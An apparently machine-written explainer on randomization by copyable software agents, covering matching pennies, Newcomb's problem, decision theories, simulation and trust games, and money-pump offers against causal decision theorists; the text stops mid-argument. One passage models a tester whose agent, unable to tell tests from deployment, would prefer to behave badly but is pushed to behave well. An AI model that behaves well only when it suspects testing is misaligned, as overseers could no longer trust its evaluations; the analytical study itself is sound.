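# Randomization by software agents whose random seeds can be reproduced

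## Random choice, prediction, and programs that can be copied

Randomization means leaving a choice to chance, for example by tossing a coin or letting a computer pick a number. Poker players and penalty takers do it because an opponent who can predict their next move can profit from it. Software agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, also face such opponents. Unlike people, they compute their random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so anyone who has the program, its inputs and its seed can run the same computation and get the same "random" choice. Whether randomizing still protects such an agent is partly a question of cryptography and partly one of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

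### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game that rewards unpredictability. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Alice wins $1 from Bob if the sides match and loses $1 to him if they differ.

If Alice always shows heads, Bob will notice, show tails every time and win every round. A weaker habit also costs her money, but less. Suppose she shows heads 60% of the time, in no particular order. If Bob always shows tails, he wins $1 in 60% of the rounds and loses $1 in the other 40%, an average gain of 20 cents a round. That average, with each payoff weighted by its probability, is the expected value of Bob's play.

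Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) give the general calculation in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*. If Alice shows tails with probability *p*, Bob's expected value is 1 − 2*p* when he shows tails and 2*p* − 1 when he shows heads. One of these is positive whenever *p* differs from one half. When *p* is one half, both are zero, so Bob breaks even on average whatever he shows. The same holds for Alice if Bob plays fifty-fifty.

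A choice made in this way, by drawing among actions with set probabilities, is a mixed strategy, and the action that results on a given occasion is the draw. For a player who tosses a fair coin, the mixed strategy is "heads with probability one half, tails with probability one half", and the draw is whichever side lands up. Alice can announce this mixed strategy and lose nothing by it. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, state the general theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss: the first player has a mixed strategy that wins her at least a certain amount on average, and the second has one that keeps his average loss from exceeding the same amount, even if each knows the other's strategy. In matching pennies that amount is zero.

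People who try to be unpredictable without a coin tend to fail. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, discuss a machine by D. W. Hagelbarger that worked on the same principle as the "mind-reading machine" Claude Shannon described in 1953. It looked for patterns in how a person's next move followed from earlier results, and it won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53%. At $1 a play it would have finished $641 ahead, whereas two fair coins would produce a gap of more than $200 over that many plays only about one time in twenty. Tian and colleagues' own program assumes that the human reasons a few steps deep. The shallowest player expects the opponent to repeat the last move, the next expects the opponent to think like the shallowest player, and so on. The program keeps updating its estimates of the person's depth of reasoning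 and how that depth changes after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers, though that is a small sample.

Much simpler methods can exploit the same weakness. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a physics paper, describes a version of the game in which the opponent is a learning program with very little memory. The program records tendencies such as "after two zeros she usually picks one".

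A player's moves can have the right frequencies and still be predictable. Pavlovic and colleagues consider tests that Alice might run on Bob's moves, with heads written as 0 and tails as 1. If she counts heads and tails, she will catch Bob if he always shows heads, but not if he strictly alternates. If she counts pairs of moves, she will catch the alternation, but not a cycle through the four possible pairs. They then join the whole numbers in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) into a single string. Taken far enough, this string contains every block of a given length equally often, so it passes every test of this kind. Yet a one-line program can print it, and anyone who guesses the program wins every round from then on. Any program that computes its own random numbers is predictable in the same way.

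If Bob is certain that Alice is tossing a fair coin, he has no reason to toss one himself, since every sequence of moves earns him zero on average. Randomizing helps him only if Alice might be predicting his moves.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways to decide

A predictor is anyone who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the choice is made. Bob is one when he studies Alice's habits. Philosophers mostly discuss predictors through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

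| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The predictor has already acted, so the agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so the CDT agent takes both.

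An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that it would most like to learn it had taken. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that learns it took only the opaque box should expect $990,000, and one that learns it took both should expect $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box and leaves the $1,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that it would do so for any predictor whose accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

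Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set it out at length in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent. If the procedure outputs "opaque box only", the model very probably gave the same output earlier and the million will be there, so the FDT agent takes only the opaque box.

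EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in a second puzzle. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning and will be there or not whatever the agent decides. A CDT agent also smokes.

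Which theory is right is still disputed. When *Scientific American* invited readers to solve Newcomb's problem, 89 of the first 148 letters favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both, according to Gardner's (1974) column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, which was given over to Nozick's reply. People who take only the opaque box point out that they end up richer. CDT's defenders usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. On this view, it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, but once the boxes are in place the rational act is still to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent reasons, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

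Neal, writing in August 2026, sides with CDT, and his argument applies to any agent a predictor can simulate. He argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If simulated thinkers are conscious, an agent deliberating about the boxes cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Its choice might then determine what goes into the opaque box, so CDT too favours leaving the $1,000.

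None of these arguments gives the agent a reason to choose at random, and Neal observes that people facing the standard problem typically have none. Nozick's version also discourages it, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. Randomizing becomes attractive when the predictor gains by correctly predicting the agent's choice, as Bob does. The seller also gains this way in the Adversarial Offer, a sale of boxes designed so that CDT buyers lose money on average.

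### Seeds, generators and copies

A predictor has to rely on outward signs to predict what a person will do, such as past moves, an interview, or perhaps a brain scan. With a software agent, the predictor may be able to get a copy of the entire program.

Four parts of such an agent matter here: the program, the inputs, the settings and the seed. The program is the list of instructions that the computer carries out. In an agent built on a language model, most of the program is model weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. The inputs include every message, file and sensor reading that reaches the program. The operator can adjust the settings, such as how far the agent may stray from its most likely choice.

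When an ordinary computer program needs a random number, it usually calls a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, divides by 16 and keeps the remainder. Starting from the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. If the program reads 8 or more as heads and anything lower as tails, the first six tosses are tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails. Starting from the seed 8, they are heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads. Either seed gives eight heads and eight tails over sixteen numbers, and then the sequence repeats.

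Suppose Alice is a program that plays matching pennies using this generator with the seed 7. Bob knows the rule and the seed, so he knows before the third round that she will show heads. He shows tails and wins the dollar, and he can win all the other rounds the same way. Alice plays heads and tails with the right frequencies, but this does not protect her. Generators in actual use work with much larger numbers, so an outsider cannot try every seed, as Bob could with these sixteen. Someone who already has the rule and the seed can still predict every choice.

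Someone with a full copy of an agent can do with the whole agent what Bob does with the toy generator. Each step of a deterministic program depends only on what is in the computer's memory and what comes in from outside. Two copies that start with the same program, settings and seed, and receive the same inputs in the same order, therefore go through the same steps and end with the same action. Running a copy so that it makes the same draw is called a replay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ideal case, in which the agent is deterministic and the predictor's representation of it is perfect. The model then always produces the same action as the agent, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe get the same answer to the same sum. A seeded program that chooses "at random" is still deterministic. A language model, which computes probabilities for the next piece of text and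 then draws from them, can be deterministic too, although an exact replay on real hardware takes some care.

The requirement of identical inputs covers everything the program reads, including the time on the computer's clock, a reply from a web page, and a bit from a device that measures electrical noise. If the original reads something that the copy does not receive, the two can diverge. An agent that someone has copied therefore needs a number that the copy lacks in order to make an unpredictable draw.

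People can be in the same position as the seeded program. Neal imagines someone who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The outcome is as good as random to that person until they do the sum, but a predictor who can simulate their thoughts in detail might do it first. A real coin is harder to predict, though Neal allows that a sufficiently fantastic simulation, covering the room as well as the mind, might predict that too.

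Whether randomizing protects an agent that others can copy therefore depends on three things. The first is whether the agent would choose to randomize, which depends on its decision theory and the problem it faces. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, for example, takes both boxes. The second is whether the predictor can learn the draw. Bob gains nothing from knowing that Alice plays fifty-fifty, but he wins every round if he has her seed. The third is whether the predictor reacts to the draw or to the probabilities behind it. Bob's winnings depend on which side of the coin Alice shows, but Nozick's predictor withholds the million from anyone it expects to randomize, so keeping the result of the toss secret does not help.

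## Knowing an agent's probabilities and knowing its draw

A predictor who studies an agent may learn only its mixed strategy, or may learn its draw as well. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases formally in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. In their set-up, a player sends a robot to play a game for him, and his opponent can pay a fixed cost to analyse the robot first. They call any such analysis simulation, whether the opponent reads the source code or runs a copy. Mixed-strategy simulation gives her the robot's probabilities, while pure-strategy simulation gives her the action it will draw.

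Their example is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the robot is a "Uniform-bot", which uses an internal random number generator to play each action a third of the time. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help an opponent, because every reply does equally well against them. But if she learns the robot's draw before each round, she can win every time, for example by playing paper when the robot is about to play rock.

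Now suppose the owner does the randomizing himself. He keeps a Rock-bot, a Paper-bot and a Scissors-bot, each of which always plays the same action, and rolls a die to decide which to send. An opponent who cannot analyse the robot faces the same odds as before. But either kind of simulation now reveals the action, because a Rock-bot's probabilities are 100% rock. The randomness protects the owner only if it enters after the opponent inspects the robot. If someone copies a seeded program along with its seed and all its inputs, the program is in effect one of these three robots, however random its code looks.

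### What each kind of knowledge costs Alice

In matching pennies, Alice shows heads with probability *p*. If Bob knows *p* but not the draw, he shows whichever side she shows less often and gains |2*p* − 1| dollars a round on average. If he knows the draw, he wins the dollar every round, whatever *p* is.

Bob may also be somewhere in between, for instance if he has obtained the seed for some rounds and not for others. Say he knows the draw with chance *r* and otherwise knows only *p*. Alice then loses, on average per round,

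*r* + (1 − *r*)|2*p* − 1|.

| Alice's chance of heads | Bob never knows the draw | Knows it 10% of the time | Knows it 50% of the time | Always knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 60% | $0.20 | $0.28 | $0.60 | $1 |
| 90% | $0.80 | $0.82 | $0.90 | $1 |

With a fair coin Alice loses exactly *r*. If Bob has a one-in-ten chance of replaying her draw, she loses as much as she would by showing heads 55% of the time to an opponent who can never replay it. The fair coin is still her best choice for any fixed *r* below 1, because *p* doesn't affect the first term. The formula assumes that Bob's chance of learning the draw doesn't depend on the draw. If his replays failed more often on tails, a failed replay would be evidence of tails.

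How large *r* gets depends partly on what a replay costs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies pure-strategy simulation, in which one player can pay to see the other's action before replying. It defines the value of that information as what the simulator could earn with it, minus what he could earn from knowing the probabilities alone. Against Alice this comes to 1 − |2*p* − 1|. When she plays fifty-fifty, a replay is worth a dollar to Bob, so if it costs him 30 cents he will buy one every round, and *r* goes to 1. The paper proves that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate can benefit only the simulator. Alice can limit the damage by becoming more predictable. If she shows heads slightly more than 85% of the time, a replay is worth less than 30 cents, so Bob stops buying and shows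 tails, and she loses about 70 cents a round instead of a dollar. To do better, she has to make the replay fail or cost more.

Economists have also studied imperfect spying. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) point to Solan and Yariv's games with espionage, in which a player pays for an unreliable signal of the other's draw, and to Young and Belmonte's oracle games, in which the chance of learning the draw depends on how much the player spends. In both, the players compete over the value of *r*.

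### Why Alice can publish her mixed strategy

If neither player can randomize, Alice loses $1 when she has to show her coin before Bob and wins $1 when he has to show his first. Moving second is therefore worth $2 more than moving first. If the players announce mixed strategies instead, whoever goes first can announce fifty-fifty and lose nothing on average, so moving second no longer gives an advantage.

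John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. His result is the minimax theorem, which Karlin and Peres state in terms of guaranteed gains and losses. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, writes it as an equality between two calculations that both give the value of the game. In the first, Alice chooses the mixed strategy that gives her the most when Bob picks the reply that is worst for her. In the second, Bob chooses the mixed strategy that gives Alice the least when she picks the reply that is best for her. The first calculation already assumes that Bob knows Alice's strategy before he chooses, so she loses nothing if he does.

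The best mix need not be fifty-fifty. Suppose one guard protects two airport terminals and stops any attack on the one where he is standing. A successful attack causes a loss of 3 at terminal A and 1 at terminal B. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker hits B and the loss is 1. If he tosses a fair coin, the attacker hits A and the average loss is 1.5. His best plan is to stand at A with probability 3/4. An attack on A then succeeds a quarter of the time and an attack on B three quarters of the time, so the average loss is 0.75 either way. The airport could publish these probabilities without increasing its average loss.

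The airport could not print the day's roster, because an attacker who had it would hit whichever terminal was unguarded, doubling the average loss to 1.5. If the roster leaks with chance *r*, the average loss is 0.75 + 0.75*r*. Keeping the guard at A every day loses 1, so the airport does better to do that when *r* is above one third. Matching pennies has no such threshold, because either fixed choice loses the whole dollar.

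In a longer game, the penalty for a known pure strategy can be just as severe. In Fog of War chess, the players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for this game that randomizes its moves. A player who never randomized would lose quickly to an opponent who knew the strategy, because the opponent could predict every move and would in effect be playing ordinary chess. In one position, White gains almost a full pawn on average by usually moving a knight and occasionally moving the queen. Poker depends less on randomizing, because chance deals each player private cards. In small poker endgames, a player can get close to the best possible result without randomizing. Likewise, an input that the predictor cannot see can partly replace randomization in a program.

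An agent that has chosen the right probabilities must also follow them when it acts. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had language models play rock-paper-scissors and a hide-and-seek game against a greedy opponent that could query them but not look inside. Models that had only their initial training were better at randomness than models that developers had trained further to be helpful and well behaved. An agent built on a model of the second kind may know that it should play each move one third of the time and still favour rock. It would then lose money to an opponent who knew its actual probabilities but not its draws.

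### Committing openly to a mixed strategy

In a zero-sum game, announcing the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts the player who announces it. Conitzer gives an exception from rock-paper-scissors, where a player committed to playing each move one third of the time passes up easy wins against someone who always plays scissors. When the players' interests partly coincide, a player can earn more by announcing a mixed strategy than by keeping it private. In Conitzer's example, a leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

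| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which is better for her whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader instead binds herself to Down before the follower moves, he plays Right and she gets 2. Her commitment must be binding, because if she only promised to play Down, she would want to switch to Up and get 3, and the follower would know it.

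She can do better still by committing to a mix of 49% Up and 51% Down. The follower then earns an average of 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he plays Right, and she earns an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the mix approaches half and half, her payoff approaches 2.5.

All of this depends on the follower seeing the leader's probabilities but not her draw. If he sees the draw, he answers Up with Left, and she gets 1 when she plays Up and 2 when she plays Down. Conitzer concludes that a leader whose draw is visible has no reason to randomize. His payoffs also imply that if the leader plays Up with probability *x*, where *x* is below one half, and the follower learns the draw with probability *r*, she earns 2 + *x*(1 − 2*r*) on average. She should therefore set *x* as close to one half as she can when *r* is below one half, and commit to Down when *r* is above one half.

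Small errors in the probabilities can also hurt the leader in this game. At 49% Up she earns 2.49, but at 51% Up the follower switches to Left and she earns 0.51. The usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that a follower who is indifferent at the switching point does what the leader prefers, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) states in its definition. An agent whose probabilities vary, or whose follower has measured them badly, should stay some distance below that point. At 40% Up the leader still earns 2.4.

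Conitzer reports that, under mild assumptions about ties, a leader who openly commits to the best mix never does worse than by playing an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The best mix is also easy to compute. For each action the follower might take, a computer finds the leader's best mix among those that make that action the follower's best reply, and keeps the best of these mixes. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published work on such computations in 2006. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

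Security agencies have used the idea, and Conitzer cites systems for Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard. Someone who watches a port for a month can work out how often patrols pass but not where tomorrow's patrol will be, which fits the model of an observed mix with a hidden draw well. Korzhyk and colleagues showed, under a minor assumption, that the defender's best open commitment in such games is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot observe the defender's mix. The defender therefore does not need to know whether the attacker has studied the patrols.

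An agent can end up worse off by reading the other side's choice. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) describe a two-by-two game in which one player has an action that is best for him whatever the other player does. When he plays it and she makes her best reply, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If he can rely on her to read his choice before she acts, he in effect moves first, so he switches to his other action. Her best reply then gives her 1 and him 2.

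### How a hidden draw can ruin a trade

The agent gains from hiding its draw in all the adversarial games so far, but it may lose from doing so in a game that depends on trust. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues (2024), an owner sends his robot to ask an investor for a $100,000 loan, with which it can make $40,000 in profit. If the robot cooperates, the two sides split the profit. If it defects, it keeps the loan. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the investor's first. Partial trust is set aside for now.

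| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation there is no deal. An owner who expects the loan does better with a robot that defects, so the investor walks out.

Suppose now that the investor can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's draw. An arrangement in which she always pays and the robot always cooperates is unstable. If she were sure the robot would cooperate, she would save the fee and lend without checking, and an owner who expected that would send a robot that defects. In the stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. With these payoffs, the owner sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, because the expected loss from lending without checking (2% of $100,000) then equals the fee. The investor pays the fee four times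 in five, because a defecting robot then succeeds one time in five and earns the same $20,000 on average as an honest one. On average, the investor gains $17,600 and the owner gains $20,000.

If the fee were halved, she would still simulate four times in five, but the owner would cut his defections to 1%. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that, in games generally, a change in the cost of simulation changes the simulated player's behaviour but not the simulator's, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium jumps. They also prove that pure-strategy simulation makes both players better off in a broad class of trust games, those in which both would gain if the simulated player could commit to an action.

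If the robot has a source of randomness that the investor cannot predict, her $2,000 fee buys her only its probability of cooperating. Suppose the owner starts with a robot that always cooperates and considers replacing it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. An investor who sees 99% still expects $18,800 from lending, so she lends, and the owner's average profit rises to $20,800. At 85% she expects $2,000, which just recovers her fee. The owner can go below 85% because she has already spent the fee by the time she decides whether to lend. She will lend as long as her expected return from the loan is positive, which is true for any cooperation rate above 100/120, or 83.3% (the paper prints 83.5%). At that threshold the owner would make $33,333 on average.

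But the investor can anticipate this. If the robot will cooperate only 83.3% of the time, lending to it is worth nothing to her on average, and she would have paid $2,000 to learn that, so she does not simulate. She must then either lend blindly or walk out, exactly as if simulation did not exist, and she walks out. The owner makes nothing, although he would have made $20,000 if she could read his robot's draws. For a software agent in this position, giving the other side a replayable copy that includes the seed can be worth money, as long as the other side can check that the agent it deals with will run on the same seed and inputs.

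Kovařík and colleagues (2024) prove that the failure is general. When the simulated player sees what the simulator does before acting, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both sides. The robot in the simple trust game effectively acts second, since its choice matters only if the investor lends. A player who moves second can threaten to punish every choice except the one he wants, and can then reduce the simulator's gain from that choice until she gets only what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. That leaves her no gain to cover the cost of simulating.

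### When the investor can trust a little

The result changes if the investor can also choose partial trust, the middle option in the table, and the robot cannot tell it from full trust. In the paper's example, she secretly registers the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, so profits are lower but the robot can steal less.

The owner again lowers his robot's cooperation rate. This time he has to stop sooner, because below a certain rate an investor who has simulated will switch from full to partial trust, which costs him money. She is indifferent between the two when 20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) equals 10*x* − 25(1 − *x*), where *x* is the cooperation rate. That gives *x* = 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper's formula is garbled, but its answer, 88.3%, is close.) At this rate the owner makes about $29,400 from full trust and would make only about $11,800 from partial trust, so he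 goes no lower. The investor expects about $5,900 from the deal, which is enough to pay for simulation.

The equilibrium has both sides mixing. With a $2,000 fee, the owner sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. The investor simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. Working through the payoffs gives the following averages:

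| What the investor can buy | Her options | Investor gains | Owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full trust or walk out | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's draw | Full trust or walk out | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| The robot's probabilities | Full trust or walk out | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's probabilities | Full, partial or no trust | about $3,400 | about $17,200 |

The investor stays ahead in the last case as long as the fee is below roughly $4,760. Walking out also remains an equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues show that mixed-strategy simulation always leaves the original equilibria in place, because nobody pays to learn probabilities they already expect. So simulation can make a better outcome possible here, but it doesn't guarantee that the two sides will reach it.

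Their theorem requires a middle option with a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust has. Full trust risks $100,000 to gain $20,000, a ratio of 0.2, and partial trust risks $25,000 to gain $10,000, a ratio of 0.4. An option to lend half the money on the same terms would also have a ratio of 0.2 and would add nothing, because the investor could get the same effect by tossing a coin between lending and walking out. The theorem also requires that the owner prefer keeping full trust to pushing the investor down a level.

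Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when two sides must coordinate before they can trade. Suppose they must first choose the same deal from several, each side prefers a different one, and every deal requires trust. Without simulation, the only equilibrium is for both to stay out. With it, the owner usually sends a robot to the investor's preferred deal and sometimes to his own. The investor then has a reason to pay for simulation, because it shows her which deal the robot will choose. In a pure coordination problem, without trust, simulation only helps the players avoid the worst mismatches, and they could do as well by settling on a good deal at the start.

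In some cases, learning the probabilities helps both sides but learning the draw does not. Suppose that after a successful deal the owner has to keep his profits in an account with a password. An investor who can foresee the robot's draws can foresee the password and empty the account, so the owner refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, she can see that the robot is willing to cooperate and that its password is random, but not what the password is, so trade can go ahead.

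Neither kind of simulation is better in every game, and working out the effect in a new game may be hard. Deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that both sides prefer is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every such problem as the games grow, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

### Tests that the investor is bound to run

The collapse of the simple trust game depends on the assumption that the investor, once she has simulated the robot, does whatever is best for her from then on. She therefore cannot credibly threaten to turn away a robot that cooperates 90% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption and acknowledge that it limits how widely their results apply. If the investor committed in advance to simulating every robot and refusing any that cooperated less than 95% of the time, she would get robots that cooperated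 95% of the time, and the trade would survive.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a tester who is bound in this way. The tester tests the agent one or more times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. The agent cannot remember earlier runs, so it does not know whether it is being tested or has been deployed. If it behaves badly in a test, the game ends and it gets a fixed payoff, normally zero. In this model, even an agent that would rather behave badly has an incentive to behave well most or all of the time.

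The trust game shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose the robot makes a fresh and unpredictable draw in every run, cooperating with probability *x*. After *n* tests it gets the loan with probability *xⁿ*, and if it does, its owner makes 100 − 80*x* thousand dollars on average. The owner's best choice is a robot that cooperates 62.5% of the time with one test, 83.3% with two, 93.75% with three, and always with four. The investor gets this result without learning any draw in advance, but she has to be bound to run the tests. If she could quietly skip them to save money, the owner would again have a reason to send a robot that defects.

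## Offers that exploit causal decision theorists, and the reply that the agent can toss a coin

In the trust games, an owner set his robot's probabilities and the robot followed them. An agent that makes its own choices will randomize only if its decision theory gives it a reason to, and causal decision theory (CDT) may not. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows that a seller who predicts a CDT agent's choices slightly better than chance can make money from it. An obvious reply is that the agent should toss a coin.

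### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about its average winnings, and for now it has no random device that the seller cannot predict.

| Seller's prediction | Contents of B1 | Contents of B2 |
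|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes B1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes B2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

The seller expects to make 25 cents on any sale. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the choice and left that box empty. She receives a dollar for the box and hands over $3 only when she was wrong, so she pays out 75 cents on average.

An EDT buyer declines, because learning that it had taken B1 would be evidence that B1 was empty. An FDT buyer also declines, because if its procedure outputs "B1", the seller's model of that procedure probably gave the same output yesterday.

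A CDT buyer holds the contents of the boxes fixed and estimates the chance that each contains money, without treating its own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted B1 and B2, and *p*₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. B1 contains money if she predicted B2 or no purchase, so the chance is *p*₂ + *p*₀. For B2 the chance is *p*₁ + *p*₀. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two chances add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be a half or more. At least a half chance of $3 is worth at least $1.50, and the box costs $1. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, it expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying one of the boxes.

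Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted B1, a 30% chance that she predicted B2 and a 10% chance that she predicted no purchase. B1 then looks worth $1.20 and B2 looks worth $2.10, so the buyer takes B2. A seller who can follow this reasoning has left B2 empty. Once the buyer has paid, it knows which box it took and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. A CDT buyer that understands the offer can foresee this regret but buys anyway.

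One defence of CDT is that nobody could predict such an agent well enough to exploit it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to predict the agent's choice of box slightly better than by guessing, which would be right half the time. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). The CDT agent buys because a half chance of more than $2 is worth more than the dollar that the box costs. The seller profits because she pays the prize with probability only 1/2 − ε, so a prize below the upper limit costs her less than a dollar on average. For example, a seller who is right 55% of the time could offer $2.10. The agent would then expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, and the seller would make an average of 5.5 cents a sale.

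People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has a copy of a deterministic program can predict its choices much better by running the copy. In an online discussion of the paper, Oesterheld described how the seller could be right exactly 75% of the time. She runs her copy of the buyer, then tosses a coin twice. Unless both tosses come up tails, she predicts the copy's choice. If both come up tails, she tosses again to decide which of the other two options to predict.

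A CDT agent can even accept a certain loss. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and the sale takes place on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, and the seller doesn't try to predict whether it will pay to cancel. On Monday the CDT buyer treats its choice on Tuesday like any other uncertain event. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

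CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, but its defenders can explain that change by the predictor's observation of the agent, after which the agent can no longer influence the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. They also consider having the agent do on Tuesday what it would have committed to on Monday. This removes the certain loss but makes no difference to the single offer, which involves only one decision.

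### What an unpredictable coin is worth to the buyer

Suppose the buyer chooses between the boxes by tossing a fair coin that the seller cannot predict. If she predicted B1 or B2, she put $3 in the other box, which the buyer picks half the time. The buyer then gets $1.50 on average for its dollar, a gain of 50 cents. If she predicted no purchase, both boxes are full and it gains $2. Her predictions can no longer be 75% accurate, since nobody can be right about a fair and hidden toss more than half the time.

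A software buyer may not have such a coin. Suppose it draws its choice from a seeded generator, and the seller can replay the draw with chance *r*, as Bob could in matching pennies. When the replay works, the box that the buyer takes is empty. When it fails, the buyer gets $3 half the time. Its average gain is

1.5(1 − *r*) − 1,

which is zero when *r* is one third and negative above that.

| Chance of a replay | Seller's accuracy | Buyer's average gain with $3 prizes | Largest prize at which the seller still profits |
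|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | +$0.50 | none above $2 |
| 10% | 55% | +$0.35 | just under $2.22 |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | $0 | just under $3 |
| 50% | 75% | −$0.25 | just under $4 |
| 100% | 100% | −$1.00 | no limit |

The row for a 50% chance that the seller can replay the draw matches the original offer. She replays half the draws and guesses the rest, so she is right 75% of the time and makes an average of 25 cents per sale.

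The threshold of one third depends on the $3 prize. If the seller knows she can replay only one draw in ten, she can lower the prize to $2.10 and make 5.5 cents a sale on average against a buyer that randomizes perfectly. If a buyer will take a box whatever the prize, a seller can exploit it with any replay chance above zero. An EDT or FDT buyer that knows *r* avoids this by working out the average gain first. With $3 prizes, it draws at random if *r* is below one third and walks away if *r* is above that. With $2.10 prizes, it walks away once *r* passes about 5%.

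Someone in the same online discussion proposed an everyday version. A stranger offers to play rock-paper-scissors, paying you $6 if you win and taking $5 if you lose, and you may refuse. You know from experience that you beat this person 30% of the time and lose 40% of the time, so you lose 20 cents a game on average. If you instead chose each move at random with equal probability, you would gain about 33 cents a game on average. But if the stranger could foresee more than one in sixteen of your random choices, you would again lose money on average.

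### Why CDT does not insist on the coin

The coin helps only if the buyer uses it, and a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers to. CDT values a fair coin toss between the two boxes at the average of their values, which cannot exceed the larger value. In the example above, the buyer valued B1 at $1.20 and B2 at $2.10, so they would value a coin toss at $1.65 and take B2 instead.

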